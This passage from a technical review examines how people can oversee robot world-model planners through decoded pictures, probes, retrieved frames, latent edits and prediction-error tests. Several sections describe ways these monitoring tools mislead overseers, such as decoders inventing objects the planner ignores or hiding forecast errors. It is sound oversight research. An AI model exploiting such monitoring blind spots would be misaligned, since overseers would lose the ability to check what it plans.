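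After training, Hegde and colleagues froze the model and fitted a plain decoder. In the decoded PushT rollouts, the T-shaped block was consistently in the right place but its rotation was blurry, and the distractors were almost entirely missing. In the object-lifting task, the gray boxes were sometimes missing and sometimes in the wrong place. The researchers believe the decoder hallucinated the misplaced boxes.

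Results from linear probes support this explanation. Averaged over six tasks, the probes recovered essentially none of the variation in the distractors' positions from the latent states, but 80 percent of the variation in the arm and the task objects. This isn't proof, because linear probes can miss information in a more complicated form. But a decoder could learn to draw the boxes without information about their position, because every training frame for this task contains them and drawing a box where boxes usually are lowers the error.

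Losing the boxes was the intended result for LeWAM. In another setting, the gray shape could be a person's hand that moves independently of the robot. The decoder could then show a hand safely to one side because of its training data, even though the planner had no information about where the hand was. An overseer who saw this decoded forecast would naturally but wrongly conclude that the planner was taking the hand into account.

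Training a decoder together with the world model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Hegde and colleagues also trained a version of Dreamer this way, and probes recovered 81 percent of the variation in the distractors' positions on the lifting task but none on a task in which one arm hands an object to another.

### Separating decoder errors from forecast errors

Decoders vary enormously in quality, even for the same kind of world model. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) fitted decoders to two LeWorldModel systems, each with latent states of 192 numbers. One system was for PushT and the other for TwoRooms, in which an agent has to get through a doorway in a dividing wall. The paper graded each decoder by comparing its squared error with the error from always showing the dataset's average image. This baseline is sensible because a decoder gets no credit for drawing the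 parts of a scene that never change.

The TwoRooms decoder's error was 324 times lower than the baseline's. The PushT decoder's error was 7.1 times lower when the researchers split a single pool of frames into training and test sets, but only 3.7 times lower on 256 fresh frames. Splitting by frame can put nearly identical neighboring frames in both sets, which may explain part of the difference. Bansal and colleagues advise using the PushT pictures to judge the block's position and the overall layout, but not treating their blur as evidence about the world model.

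They also used the three-row comparison of real frames, decoded encodings of those frames, and decoded forecasts. A difference between the first two rows can come from the encoder as well as the decoder, though they attribute it only to the decoder. If the encoder had dropped the block's exact angle, no decoder could recover it, and the second row would be blurry. A difference between the second and third rows suggests a problem with the forecast, though the decoder may also respond badly to an unfamiliar latent state.

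On TwoRooms, the second row matched the first throughout, but the third did not. The forecast was accurate for the first block of five actions, with a latent error of 0.10, but the error then jumped to at least 1.85. The later blocks were incomplete, so their errors aren't strictly comparable. On PushT, the error grew gradually from 0.009 to 0.074 over five blocks.

*LePlanner* describes the TwoRooms failure in two incompatible ways. In the caption of the pictures, the forecast agent gets stuck at the wall while the real one goes through the doorway. In the main text, the predictor crosses a wall when it shouldn't. One of these is presumably a slip, but the difference matters for safety. A forecast of getting stuck makes the planner too cautious, while a forecast of passing through a solid wall could lead to a collision. Even with a nearly exact decoder, someone still has to describe the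 picture correctly.

The three-row comparison requires knowing what actually happened, so overseers can make it only after the robot has acted. It can show how reliable the pictures have been for similar actions, but it can't check the picture of an action still waiting for approval.

### Pictures of plans that a search has chosen

The pictures become harder to interpret when a planner has selected the forecast. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a second level of planning to LeWorldModel. A high-level planner searches for a series of intermediate latent states, or subgoals, and the original planner then steers toward each one. The researchers tested the system on PushT with goals 25, 50 and 75 steps away.

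With goals 50 steps away, the best standard version of the two-level system succeeded in 38.7 percent of attempts, less than the original planner's 52.7 percent. When Caselli and colleagues replaced the chosen subgoals with encodings of real future frames, success rose to 73.3 percent. So the lower-level planner could follow good subgoals, but the search was supplying bad ones. The decoder's images were a useful hint of this, because they showed the chosen subgoals as diffuse shapes that didn't match any position the block could reach.

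However, the researchers compared decoded subgoals from the search with camera frames that had not been through the decoder, so the decoder itself could have caused some of the blur. A later result makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. When they restricted the search to stay near action sequences from the training data, the decoded subgoals became sharper, and the success rate rose to 48.7 percent with goals 50 steps away and from 15.3 to 32.7 percent with goals 75 steps away.

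The end of a plan can look much better than the middle. In a two-stage plan, Caselli and colleagues measured how far the forecasts were from the correct latent states:

| Source of the actions | Error at the first stage | Error at the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions from the dataset | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Actions chosen by the search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The search minimizes the distance between the last forecast and the goal, so it finds actions that make this distance tiny, even though the intermediate forecast is poor. A picture of the last forecast would probably look almost exactly like the goal, so a person who checked only that picture would approve a plan that is likely to fail. Overseers should therefore decode the whole rollout and pay particular attention to the parts the planner wasn't optimizing.

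### Training the decoder on rollouts

Another remedy is to train the decoder on longer forecasts. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) tested this on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system whose states each consist of 64 numbers and whose correct solution is available for comparison. The standard version of the model trained its decoder on encodings of real states and on forecasts one step ahead. In the new version, training also ran the model on its own output for 128 steps, decoded every step, and penalized the difference from the correct solution.

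The decoded forecasts then stayed usable, meaning their error was below half the system's normal variation, for 6.97 time units on average, compared with 3.87 for the standard version. Both versions had the same number of parameters. Rollouts in both drifted away from the encodings of the true states, but at the same amount of drift, the new version's decoded states had lower errors. The advantage grew from a factor of 1.4 to 2.5 as Shah and Shrestha widened the latent state from 16 to 48 numbers. This may be because a larger latent space has more directions in which a forecast can drift away from anything the decoder was trained on. That would be a concern for V-JEPA 2-AC, whose latent states are far larger, though four widths on one equation are weak evidence for it.

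The extra loss also changed the encoder and the predictor, so the better results came partly from better forecasts. Overseers who receive a finished world model can't repeat that training, but they could freeze the model and train only the decoder, pairing each forecast with the frame that followed.

This has a serious drawback for oversight, because the decoder can learn to correct the predictor's errors instead of showing them. Suppose a predictor always places the cup two centimeters too low. A decoder trained on its forecasts and the real outcomes will learn to draw the cup two centimeters higher. Its pictures will match the later camera frames better, but the planner will still act on a cup position that is too low, and people checking the pictures will not see the error.

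A decoder trained only on real encodings doesn't learn such corrections, so it is better suited to diagnosis, even if its pictures are worse. Overseers could also keep one decoder of each kind. If the two consistently disagree about the height of the cup, the decoder trained on forecasts has probably learned to correct a systematic error in them.

Where people can observe everything that matters, avoiding latent forecasts may be simpler. Shah and Shrestha also trained a model that predicted the 64 numbers directly. Its forecasts needed no decoder and stayed usable for 7.00 time units, the same as those of their best latent model.

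### Showing real frames instead

Overseers can look up real images instead of generating them with a decoder. They encode a large archive of camera frames once, then retrieve the frames whose encodings are nearest to each forecast. This removes the risk that a decoder will add a misplaced box.

Retrieval can also supply facts that aren't visible. For example, the Droid dataset records the gripper's position and how far open it is for every frame. If an archive also included force readings, the readings for the frames nearest a forecast would show how hard the gripper was pressing in similar situations. They would be only indirect evidence about the forecast, since moments with similar encodings may involve very different forces.

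Unlike a decoder, the method fails by returning archived frames even when none of them resemble the forecast. If the archive contains no falling cups, a forecast of one will retrieve frames of standing cups. Overseers therefore need to see the distance from the forecast to each retrieved frame, along with the usual distance between neighboring real frames. Even a short distance can be misleading with a grid of patches, because a small cup contributes little to the total.

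It also helps to look at several of the nearest frames. If the latent state omits the cup, some will show a table with a cup and some a table without one, in roughly the same proportions as the archive. Like variation among diffusion samples, this mixture can indicate the omission, but here anyone can also trace each image back to its original recording.

### Do the pictures predict what the robot will do?

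These checks all concern the relation between a picture and a latent state. Whether the picture helps predict the result matters more to someone deciding whether to let a robot act. To test this directly, a person can look at the decoded forecast of each chosen action, without knowing the outcome, and record a prediction of whether the action will succeed. The robot then acts, and someone else records what happened.

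The score has to account for the usual success rate. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere, so a viewer who always predicted success would be right 80 percent of the time without looking at anything. The score should therefore measure how many failures the viewer catches and how many successes the viewer wrongly flags. Suppose the viewer flags five of the 20 attempts, including three of the four failures. Flagging five attempts at random would catch at least three failures about 3 percent of the time, so even this good result would need more trials to be convincing.

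The existing results suggest only a loose connection between the forecast and the outcome. In the TwoRooms example, the forecast went badly wrong after the first block, but because the agent kept replanning, it still ended 15.5 pixels from its goal, just within the 16 pixels allowed. Caselli and colleagues found that success also depended on how the robot used its subgoals. With the restricted search and otherwise identical settings, the robot reached goals 50 steps away 34.7 percent of the time if the planner kept choosing new subgoals and 64.0 percent if it kept to its first series. For goals 75 steps away, choosing new subgoals worked better, with 32.7 percent success compared with 22.0 percent. A picture of a subgoal doesn't show which of these rules the robot will follow.

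A fair test should therefore score individual actions as well as whole attempts, using the actions the planner selects. It also needs a record of success that doesn't depend only on the robot's camera, since the gripper may hide the cup in the final frame.

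## Can probes read out the facts people care about?

A person deciding whether to let a robot set down a cup may only need to know how far the cup will be from the edge of the table, and may not need a picture. A probe trained on examples with known answers can give that distance as a number. It can also estimate something invisible, such as the gripper's force.

A linear probe multiplies every number in the latent state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

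θ̂ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the numbers in the latent state, b is a constant, and θ̂ is the probe's estimate of the fact θ. When the latent state is a grid of patches, researchers often average the patches first. A cup that covers 4 of 256 patches then makes up less than 2 percent of the average. An attentive probe learns which patches to weight heavily, so it can find a small object more easily, but it is also a more powerful model.

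The usual score is the held-out R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)² / Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)²

The sums run over held-out examples, which the probe did not see in training, and θ̄ is the average answer. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative score. As with decoders, the held-out examples should come from separate recordings.

Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel's encodings of PushT, the task with the T-shaped block. Their linear probes accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in the block's position but only 81 percent of the variation in its angle. A small neural network raised the figure for the angle to 98 percent. The encodings therefore contain the angle, but a linear probe can't fully extract it. Some of the blur in the block's rotation in decoded PushT pictures may come from the decoder.

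A probe with a high R² may still be too inaccurate for a safety decision. If cup positions vary with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, an R² of 0.98 leaves a typical error of 1.4 centimeters. That error is too large if the cup will stand 1 centimeter from the edge. Overseers need the error in centimeters, measured on cups near the edge.

### When the probe does the work

A powerful probe may compute the answer itself. In the extreme case where the latent state is a copy of the camera frame, a large enough probe could learn to find the cup in it, but its success would not be evidence of what the world model had learned. A probe that receives the cup's present position and the planned action could also work out where the cup will end up, even if the model's forecast is wrong.

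The standard check for memorization is a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019 for language models. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task. For the robot, researchers could assign each of 50 cups a random fake weight and test the probe on new frames of the same cups. If it scores 0.90 on real weights and 0.85 on fake ones, it is probably identifying each cup and returning a memorized weight. A control score near zero would make that explanation less likely.

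Control tasks don't detect every shortcut. If large cups are usually heavier, a simple probe can estimate weight from size and still have high selectivity. Researchers can rule this out only by using cups that look the same but weigh different amounts.

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) argues that control tasks leave the basic problem unsolved and proposes a probe that has no labels to learn. Liu ran 48 short videos of five activities through a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder and sorted the encodings of individual patches into eight numbered clusters, without using the names of activities or objects. Liu then compared pairs of activities, such as archery and bowling, by how often each cluster occurred in them.

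The frequencies differed in all three pairs, but knowing a patch's symbol gave only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the activity, while telling two equally common activities apart takes one bit. In an earlier version, Liu averaged the patches at each moment, and the difference between archery and bowling was not statistically significant.

The method reduces the risk that a probe learns the answer from labels, but people still have to work out what each symbol stands for. Liu chose archery and bowling to represent different grips, but the videos also differ in background, and the symbols may reflect that instead. An overseer couldn't use the symbols to find out where a cup will be.

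### Reading the present and reading the forecast

Most probing studies examine encodings of frames the camera has already recorded. Overseers of a planner need to probe forecasts, which may lack facts that the encodings contain.

V-JEPA 2's results on action anticipation illustrate the difference. The task is to name what a person in a kitchen video will do next, and the model's best score was 39.7 percent, counting a prediction as correct if the true action was among its top five guesses. But Assran and colleagues found that the probe did worse with only the predictor's outputs than with only the encoder's. A hand moving toward a tap already indicates the next action, so a probe can anticipate it from the present scene. A good anticipation score is therefore weak evidence that the forecast itself contains the action.

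*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) describes a cleaner test. Researchers train a probe D only on encodings of real frames and then freeze it. They apply it to the encoding of the next real frame, E(o), and to the forecast of that frame, ẑ. With s as the true physical state and d as a measure of error, the excess error is

d(D(ẑ), s) − d(D(E(o)), s)

The second term is the probe's error even when it reads the real outcome, so this is a numerical version of the three-row comparison used for decoders. It has the same weakness, because the probe was never trained on forecasts and may misread them.

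A simulator can also turn probe readings into pictures. In *JEPA-x*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to read the positions of the gripper and the object it handles. They applied it to forecasts and entered the positions into a simulator, which drew the scene. In one task, the arm had to stack an eraser on a block. Given the same actions, an ordinary model forecast that the eraser would end up on the table beside the block, while their improved model forecast that it would end up on top. The average position error at the end of the rollouts was 3.1 centimeters for the ordinary model and 1.4 centimeters for the improved one. This method avoids the objects that a decoder can invent, but the simulator supplies everything the probe doesn't read, so a person's hand would be missing unless someone had trained a probe for it.

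### PokeWorld

Objects that look alike but behave differently are the subject of the most informative probing experiment so far. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built PokeWorld, a simulated two-dimensional arena in which a robot finger pushes one object. Each episode has its own values for three hidden properties: the object's mass m, its drag γ and its contact stiffness k. None of them affects how the object looks. Its velocity v changes according to

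m · dv/dt = k · d^(3/2) · n − γ · m · v + wall force

where d is how far the finger presses into the object and n is the direction of contact. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's velocity. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down: after one second it keeps 61 percent of its speed at the lowest drag and 2 percent at the highest. Stiffness mainly affects how high and how brief the peak of the contact force is, and it barely changes the motion.

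A low probe score could mean that the sensor data didn't contain enough information about the property. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, with the right answers as labels, to estimate each property from 16 steps of sensor data. They used its R² on held-out data as the recovery reference. For stretches with contact, the reference was 0.71 for mass, 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness. Drag is hard to estimate in these stretches because the object rarely glides freely. On pure glides, the reference for drag was 0.99.

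They then trained small world models that differed in what they received and what they had to predict. All of them predicted future latent states, and some also predicted the finger's motion or the readings of its touch sensor. This table gives the R² of linear probes on stretches with contact, averaged over three training runs:

| Inputs | Sensor readings the model had to predict | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
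|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Camera, finger motion, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Camera | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Camera | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Camera | Finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Camera, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| *Recovery reference, all sensors* | – | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

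The model in the second row received every touch reading, yet the probe recovered nothing about stiffness from its latent states. The model in the fourth row had to predict the touch readings without receiving them, and the probe scored 0.43 on stiffness. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks barely changed the stiffness scores, so the simplicity of the probe doesn't explain the gap.

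Tan and colleagues clarified the cause with another test, in which they gradually reduced how much the moments of contact counted in the touch loss. The R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, then 0.10, then zero. Training keeps a property if it helps to predict a target, and stiffness helps to predict the force of an impact but hardly helps to predict the next picture. Stiffness was also unreadable in a camera-only model that they trained to reconstruct pixels, so the problem isn't specific to latent prediction.

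The recovery reference is useful, but probes can exceed it. For stiffness, a probe on a camera-only world model scored 0.43, while the reference from camera data alone was −0.03. This may be because the reference network received only the object's trajectory, extracted from the frames, while the world model received whole frames that included the finger. When Tan and colleagues trained a world model directly on the right answers, the readouts of drag and stiffness also exceeded their references.

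### Force readings from real robots

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on RH20T, a collection of recordings from real robot arms with cameras and force sensors at the wrist. They trained on 2,947 episodes from one type of arm and tested on 12 tasks absent from the training data. The R² for the current force was −0.16 when a model received force readings but had to predict only latent states, and 0.88 when it also had to predict force.

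The same network scored 0.91 before any training, because its random weights passed the force readings through in a form that a probe could use. Training on latent targets alone made them unreadable to the probe. The score of 0.88 therefore shows that the model preserved an input, not that it learned anything about force. The scores for the force 0.4 seconds later are better evidence of learning. The trained model scored 0.47, the untrained one scored 0.38, and guessing that the force would stay the same scored 0.31.

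Predicting touch without receiving it did not help, unlike in PokeWorld. A model that received only camera images and had to predict force scored −0.21, perhaps because small grayscale images contain few clues about force. On a second type of arm, the model that both received and predicted force was also the only one to score above zero on new tasks.

These results suggest that adding a sensor may not be enough when information is missing. For example, if we put a sensor on the latch of the folding table leaf, training could make its signal unreadable unless the model also has to predict that signal, because the latch rarely affects the next few frames.

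### What short and long horizons lose

Speed is easy to lose in a similar way. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) argues formally that a model can't learn velocity from a target that encodes only one frame, because a still frame shows where an object is, not how fast it is moving. Goal photographs also omit speed. A cup sliding through the goal position matches the photograph as well as a cup standing there does, so comparing latent states with the photograph gives a planner no basis for choosing the stationary cup.

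PokeWorld suggests a partial remedy, which is to make the model predict further ahead. A small difference in speed hardly changes the next frame, but it changes the frame 16 steps later. When Tan and colleagues made a camera-only model predict 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead instead of only 1, the R² for velocity rose from 0.30 to 0.64 and the R² for position from 0.85 to 0.99.

Predicting further ahead can also discard information. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, stacked several JEPAs so that each level has its own latent space and predicts further ahead than the one below. They tested it in a maze with a four-legged robot and in a set of rooms where a second object moves independently and sometimes jumps to a random place. Probes could locate the agent accurately at every level, but at higher levels they increasingly failed to recover the pose of the robot's legs or the location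 of the second object.

This loss can help the planner. In the maze, a three-level model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts, against 18 percent for a single-level model. Part of the gain came from measuring progress in a space without irrelevant detail. But if the second object were a person, a probe might easily find the person at the bottom level while the top level, which chooses the route, has no information about them. Overseers would have to probe each level that makes decisions.

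The effect was strong where some parts of the scene changed much faster than others, and weak in the two simulated manipulation tasks. On the Droid videos, Zhang and colleagues found a worse problem. The rooms and lighting differ from one recording to the next but stay the same within each, so a model can predict well by encoding the room and leaving out the robot arm. Planning failed completely until they added a loss that required the arm's action to be recoverable from the latent states.

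### Facts that are readable and facts that are used

Suppose a probe correctly reports that the cup is heavy. The predictor may still forecast its motion as if it were light. To find out, Tan and colleagues measured forecast dependence, the degree to which a model's forecasts change with a fact as the real outcomes do. They calculated it as a slope ratio:

S = (change in the forecast per unit of the fact) / (change in the real outcome per unit of the fact)

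Both changes are regression slopes that control for the starting situation and the other hidden properties. If each extra unit of drag shortens real glides by 10 centimeters and forecast glides by 5, S is 0.5. A value of 1 means the forecasts change with the fact as much as the real outcomes do, 0 means they don't change with it, and a negative value means they change in the wrong direction.

For the model with all sensors as inputs and targets, the probe's R² for drag was only 0.12 on stretches with contact. It was much higher on pure glides but still well below the reference of 0.99. Yet as drag increased, the model's predicted glides shortened at almost exactly the right rate (slope ratio 1.04), although they were somewhat too short overall. An overseer who relied on the probe would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned little about drag.

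The opposite case, where a probe reads a property correctly but the model forecasts its effect wrongly, is more worrying. Tan and colleagues trained another model with extra targets, such as how quickly the logarithm of the object's speed falls during a glide, that made the hidden properties easy to read. A linear probe could then read drag almost perfectly on the same glides, but the model's forecast glides got longer as drag increased. A person could see an accurate reading of high drag next to a forecast that the cup will slide further because of it.

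Further tests measured this gap. They started at the point where each property matters, which was a push for mass, an impact for stiffness and the release of a moving object for drag. For mass and stiffness, the slope ratio refers to the difference the action makes.

| Property | Measure | Ordinary targets | Extra physical targets | True values supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | R² | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
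| | Slope ratio | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | R² | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| | Slope ratio | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag | R² | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| | Slope ratio | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

Extra targets made mass and drag much easier for probes to read, but the model used them only a little more in its forecasts. Results were better for stiffness because the model was already predicting peak force, which depends directly on it. Even when Tan and colleagues supplied the true values, the forecasts responded to mass and drag only about half as strongly as they should have.

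The last stage of the network, which turns its internal state into a forecast, seems to be a large part of the problem. Tan and colleagues froze the model with the extra targets and trained new versions of this stage for the pushing test. The usual training, on future latent states, gave a relative error of 0.34 and a slope ratio of 0.18. Training on the difference that the push makes lowered the error to 0.19 and raised the slope ratio to 0.60. So the information about mass was available, and the usual training had left much of it unused.

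Accuracy can't replace this test either. The same training on the model with ordinary targets also reduced the error to 0.19, but the slope ratio was 0.06. Its forecasts were fairly accurate on average but barely changed with mass, so they could be badly wrong for an unusually heavy object.

Overseers could run a similar test on a real robot. They would fill identical opaque cups with measured amounts of sand, have the arm push each one the same way, and compare how the forecasts and the real movements change with weight. They would need to know the weights of only the test cups, but they would also need a way to read movement from the forecast. Tan and colleagues used a linear position probe for mass and drag, so errors in that probe would also distort the slope ratio.

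PokeWorld is a small test case, with three hidden properties and models of about five million parameters. The models in the table also received the object's position and velocity directly. Larger models may make more facts readable without special targets, but we would still need to test whether the forecasts depend on those facts.

### Making latent states readable from the start

Developers could also reserve part of the latent state for facts that people understand. *Phys-JEPA* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for time series such as weather records. It splits the latent state into a physical part and a residual part, and trains a small network G to read quantities such as temperature and pressure from the physical part. The training losses penalize errors in the present and forecast readings, and in the change from one to the other. An overseer could keep G and use it to read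 each forecast.

The effects on accuracy were small and mixed. For forecasts 24 steps ahead, squared error was 1.7 percent lower than a standard forecaster's on weather and 2.7 percent lower on road traffic, but 0.8 percent higher on electricity use. Each figure comes from a single training run. The design also has a loophole, because the final forecast depends on both parts of the latent state. The physical part could give a correct temperature while the residual part drives the forecast toward a different one. To catch this, overseers would have to compare G's readings with the final output. They can do that here because this model, unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, also predicts observations.

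Similar designs exist for robots. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) adds training losses that tie each latent state to the robot's recorded state, and each pair of latent states to the change between them. This needs no simulator, because robots routinely record their joint angles. But joint angles don't describe the objects the robot handles, such as a cup. In *PhyLatent* (2026), which also trains on physical quantities, a probe on a cube-moving task reached an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for LeWorldModel. The largest gain was for the position and shape of the gripper, while the readout of the cube improved only modestly. The paper warns that its probe is not an independent test, because the model was trained on related targets.

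Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of readability improves forecasts. They started from LeWorldModel and trained it on 22 combinations of objects and tasks in simulation. In one version, they added a loss to make the physical state readable from the latent state. In another, JEPA-x, they gave the physical state its own encoder. They trained the predictor to forecast from either images or physical states and to match the future encodings of both. To measure forecasting fairly, they froze each encoder and trained a new predictor on it.

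| Model | R² for object position | Forecast drift (lower is better) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6% |
| Latent state must reveal physical state | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7% |
| JEPA-x | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2% |

The more readable model was no better than the original at forecasting or control, while JEPA-x was much better at both but no more readable. However, the original's probe score was already 0.978, which left little room for improvement. On a simpler block-moving task, where the original scored 0.879, the readability loss did help, reducing drift from 0.507 to 0.393 and raising success from 64.9 to 70.2 percent. The relation between readability and forecasting evidently depends on the task, so a high probe score can't replace testing the forecasts themselves.

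JEPA-x may be useful for oversight if overseers keep the encoder for physical states, which Wen and colleagues discard after training. Overseers could use coordinates to describe a situation, such as a cup lying on the floor, then encode that description and measure how close the forecast is to the encoding. Wen and colleagues did not test this use. It would work only for situations that the simulator can describe, and it would need to be tested separately on real robots.

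### Editing a latent state

Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses a fact by changing the fact inside the model. If they edit a latent state so that a probe reads a higher speed, a predictor that uses speed should forecast a longer slide.

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, made such edits in V-JEPA 2's encoder, using simulated videos of a moving ball. They first probed each layer for the ball's direction of motion, which linear probes could read reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to separate physically possible videos from impossible ones. Readouts of physical information were best in the middle layers and got worse toward the output. This matters for V-JEPA 2-AC because its predictor works with the encoder's output, not its middle layers.

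Joseph and colleagues tested how many separate directions in the latent space carry the ball's motion. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it used, and trained another on what remained. They could repeat this 40 to 50 times before the probes did no better than chance, and up to 80 times near the output. Editing along a single probe's direction had almost no effect, leaving the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the intended angle, but editing along all of the directions together brought it within half a degree.

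A successful probe therefore doesn't identify the only place where a model stores a fact. If overseers tried to correct a wrong value by changing only the numbers that one probe reads, most copies of the old value would remain.

Joseph and colleagues also disabled short-range connections between patches in the layers where direction first becomes readable. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying photographs fell only from 33.7 to 33.1 percent. This links the readout to a specific part of the network's computation, which a probe alone can't do.

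However, they judged the edits by the direction that could afterward be decoded from the encoder, not by a predictor's forecast. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) also edits a video encoder, VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels. For a robot's planner, researchers would have to edit the encoder's output, run the predictor with the same actions, and compare the change in the forecast with the change in a real or simulated outcome. The edited state would also have to resemble the encoding of a real scene, because an unrealistic input might be the only reason for a strange forecast.

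## Do a model's prediction errors show when its forecasts are wrong?

A robot's software can check a forecast without a picture or a labeled fact. It stores the latent forecast ẑ, carries out the action, encodes the next camera frame o, and measures how far apart the two results are:

e = d(ẑ, E(o))

This distance is the prediction error. Training already minimizes it, so overseers need no extra network to compute it. If the error is far above its usual level when the arm sets a cup down, the forecast probably missed something.

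The prediction error can be measured only after the cup has landed or fallen, which is too late to protect it. The error can still be used to stop the next action, and a long record of errors may show where the model is unreliable.

The check also compares two outputs of the same encoder, so it can miss anything the encoder leaves out, such as a spill.

The error also has no physical unit. Multiplying every latent state by ten would multiply a squared error by a hundred without changing what any forecast implies about the cup. Overseers therefore can't interpret an error of 0.4 until they know the usual error for correct forecasts and how much larger it is for wrong ones.

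### Impossible events as a test

Developmental psychologists study what infants know about objects with violation-of-expectation tests. They show infants two similar scenes, one of which contains something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible scene. Researchers test models in a similar way, by running a model on videos of both scenes and counting a success if its prediction error is higher for the impossible one. They call this error "surprise", but it is only the distance between what the model predicted and what it then observed.

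Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, ran this test on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. At each starting frame t, the model encodes C frames and forecasts the encodings of the next M:

Sₜ = ‖ P(E(C past frames)) − Ē(M future frames) ‖₁

The target encoder Ē processes the past and future frames together, but the comparison uses only the future part. Averaging Sₜ over each video gives a single score.

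Guessing would get half the pairs right. V-JEPA got 98 percent right on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes, 66 percent on GRASP, which covers more kinds of physics, and 62 percent on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks.

The GRASP average combines very different results. A smaller V-JEPA scored 98 percent on whether objects fall without support, compared with 58 percent for untrained networks. (Untrained networks can beat chance because some paired videos also differ in irrelevant ways.) On solidity and collision, the model was not significantly better than untrained networks. A robot monitor would especially need to handle these two properties, since they determine what happens when an arm touches a cup or a hand.

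Garrido and colleagues also chose the context length C separately for each property to get the highest score. Their figures therefore show what the model can achieve, but a monitor would need settings fixed in advance. They found that fixing the context at two frames lowered V-JEPA's score only slightly. But *Time-JEPA* (2026), which used two past frames and 14 future ones throughout, reports only 50.7 percent on GRASP for the original V-JEPA and 57.8 percent for a version trained with physical time series. The two studies average over properties differently, so tuning may not explain the whole gap between their scores.

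Comparing paired possible and impossible videos is also easier than real monitoring. In the IntPhys test of whether objects persist, the impossible video's average error was about 0.008 higher than that of its possible partner. But the possible videos' errors had a standard deviation of 0.016, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. A robot produces only one video, with no possible version of the same scene for comparison. Using the highest error in each video instead of the average helped considerably, giving 0.61 for impossible videos and 0.58 for possible ones, with standard deviations of about 0.01 and 0.02.

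### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of IntPhys, with photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods when objects are out of view. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle across it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible only without the obstacle. Each motion appears in both a possible and an impossible video, so a model can't succeed by reacting to the motion alone.

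| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (video generator) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 (pixel prediction) | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language model) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The main-set figures are each model's best result over several settings. The held-out figures are less affected by this kind of selection, because the answers are private and models can be scored only through Meta's *Leaderboard*. V-JEPA 2's 56.4 percent is 97 of 172 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time. People also had the harder task of judging one video at a time. The predictive models' accuracy was even closer to chance when Bordes and colleagues gave them single videos.

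Later studies have mostly trained probes on this benchmark instead of using prediction error. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), every model except a simple image compressor scored between roughly 55 and 68 percent on each kind of physics. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2's scores range from 41 percent with a linear probe to 78 percent with one that can attend to different moments. All the paper's scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests a very small test set. Reducing each video to one frame cut the 78 percent to about 18, so guessing probably scores well below 50 percent on this measure, and the figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

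Results also depend on which encoder layers are used. A V-JEPA 2 predictor did best on the original violation-of-expectation test with the middle layers, where Joseph and colleagues also got the best physical readouts.

### High error in the wrong place

A correct answer on a pair doesn't guarantee that the impossible event caused the higher error. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches and moments where each impossible video differs from its partner. They then compared the error there with the usual average over all predicted patches.

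For an early version of a V-JEPA model that they trained on video from cameras worn by young children, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs:

| | Right at the marked patches | Wrong at the marked patches |
|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole video | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole video | 24 | 60 |

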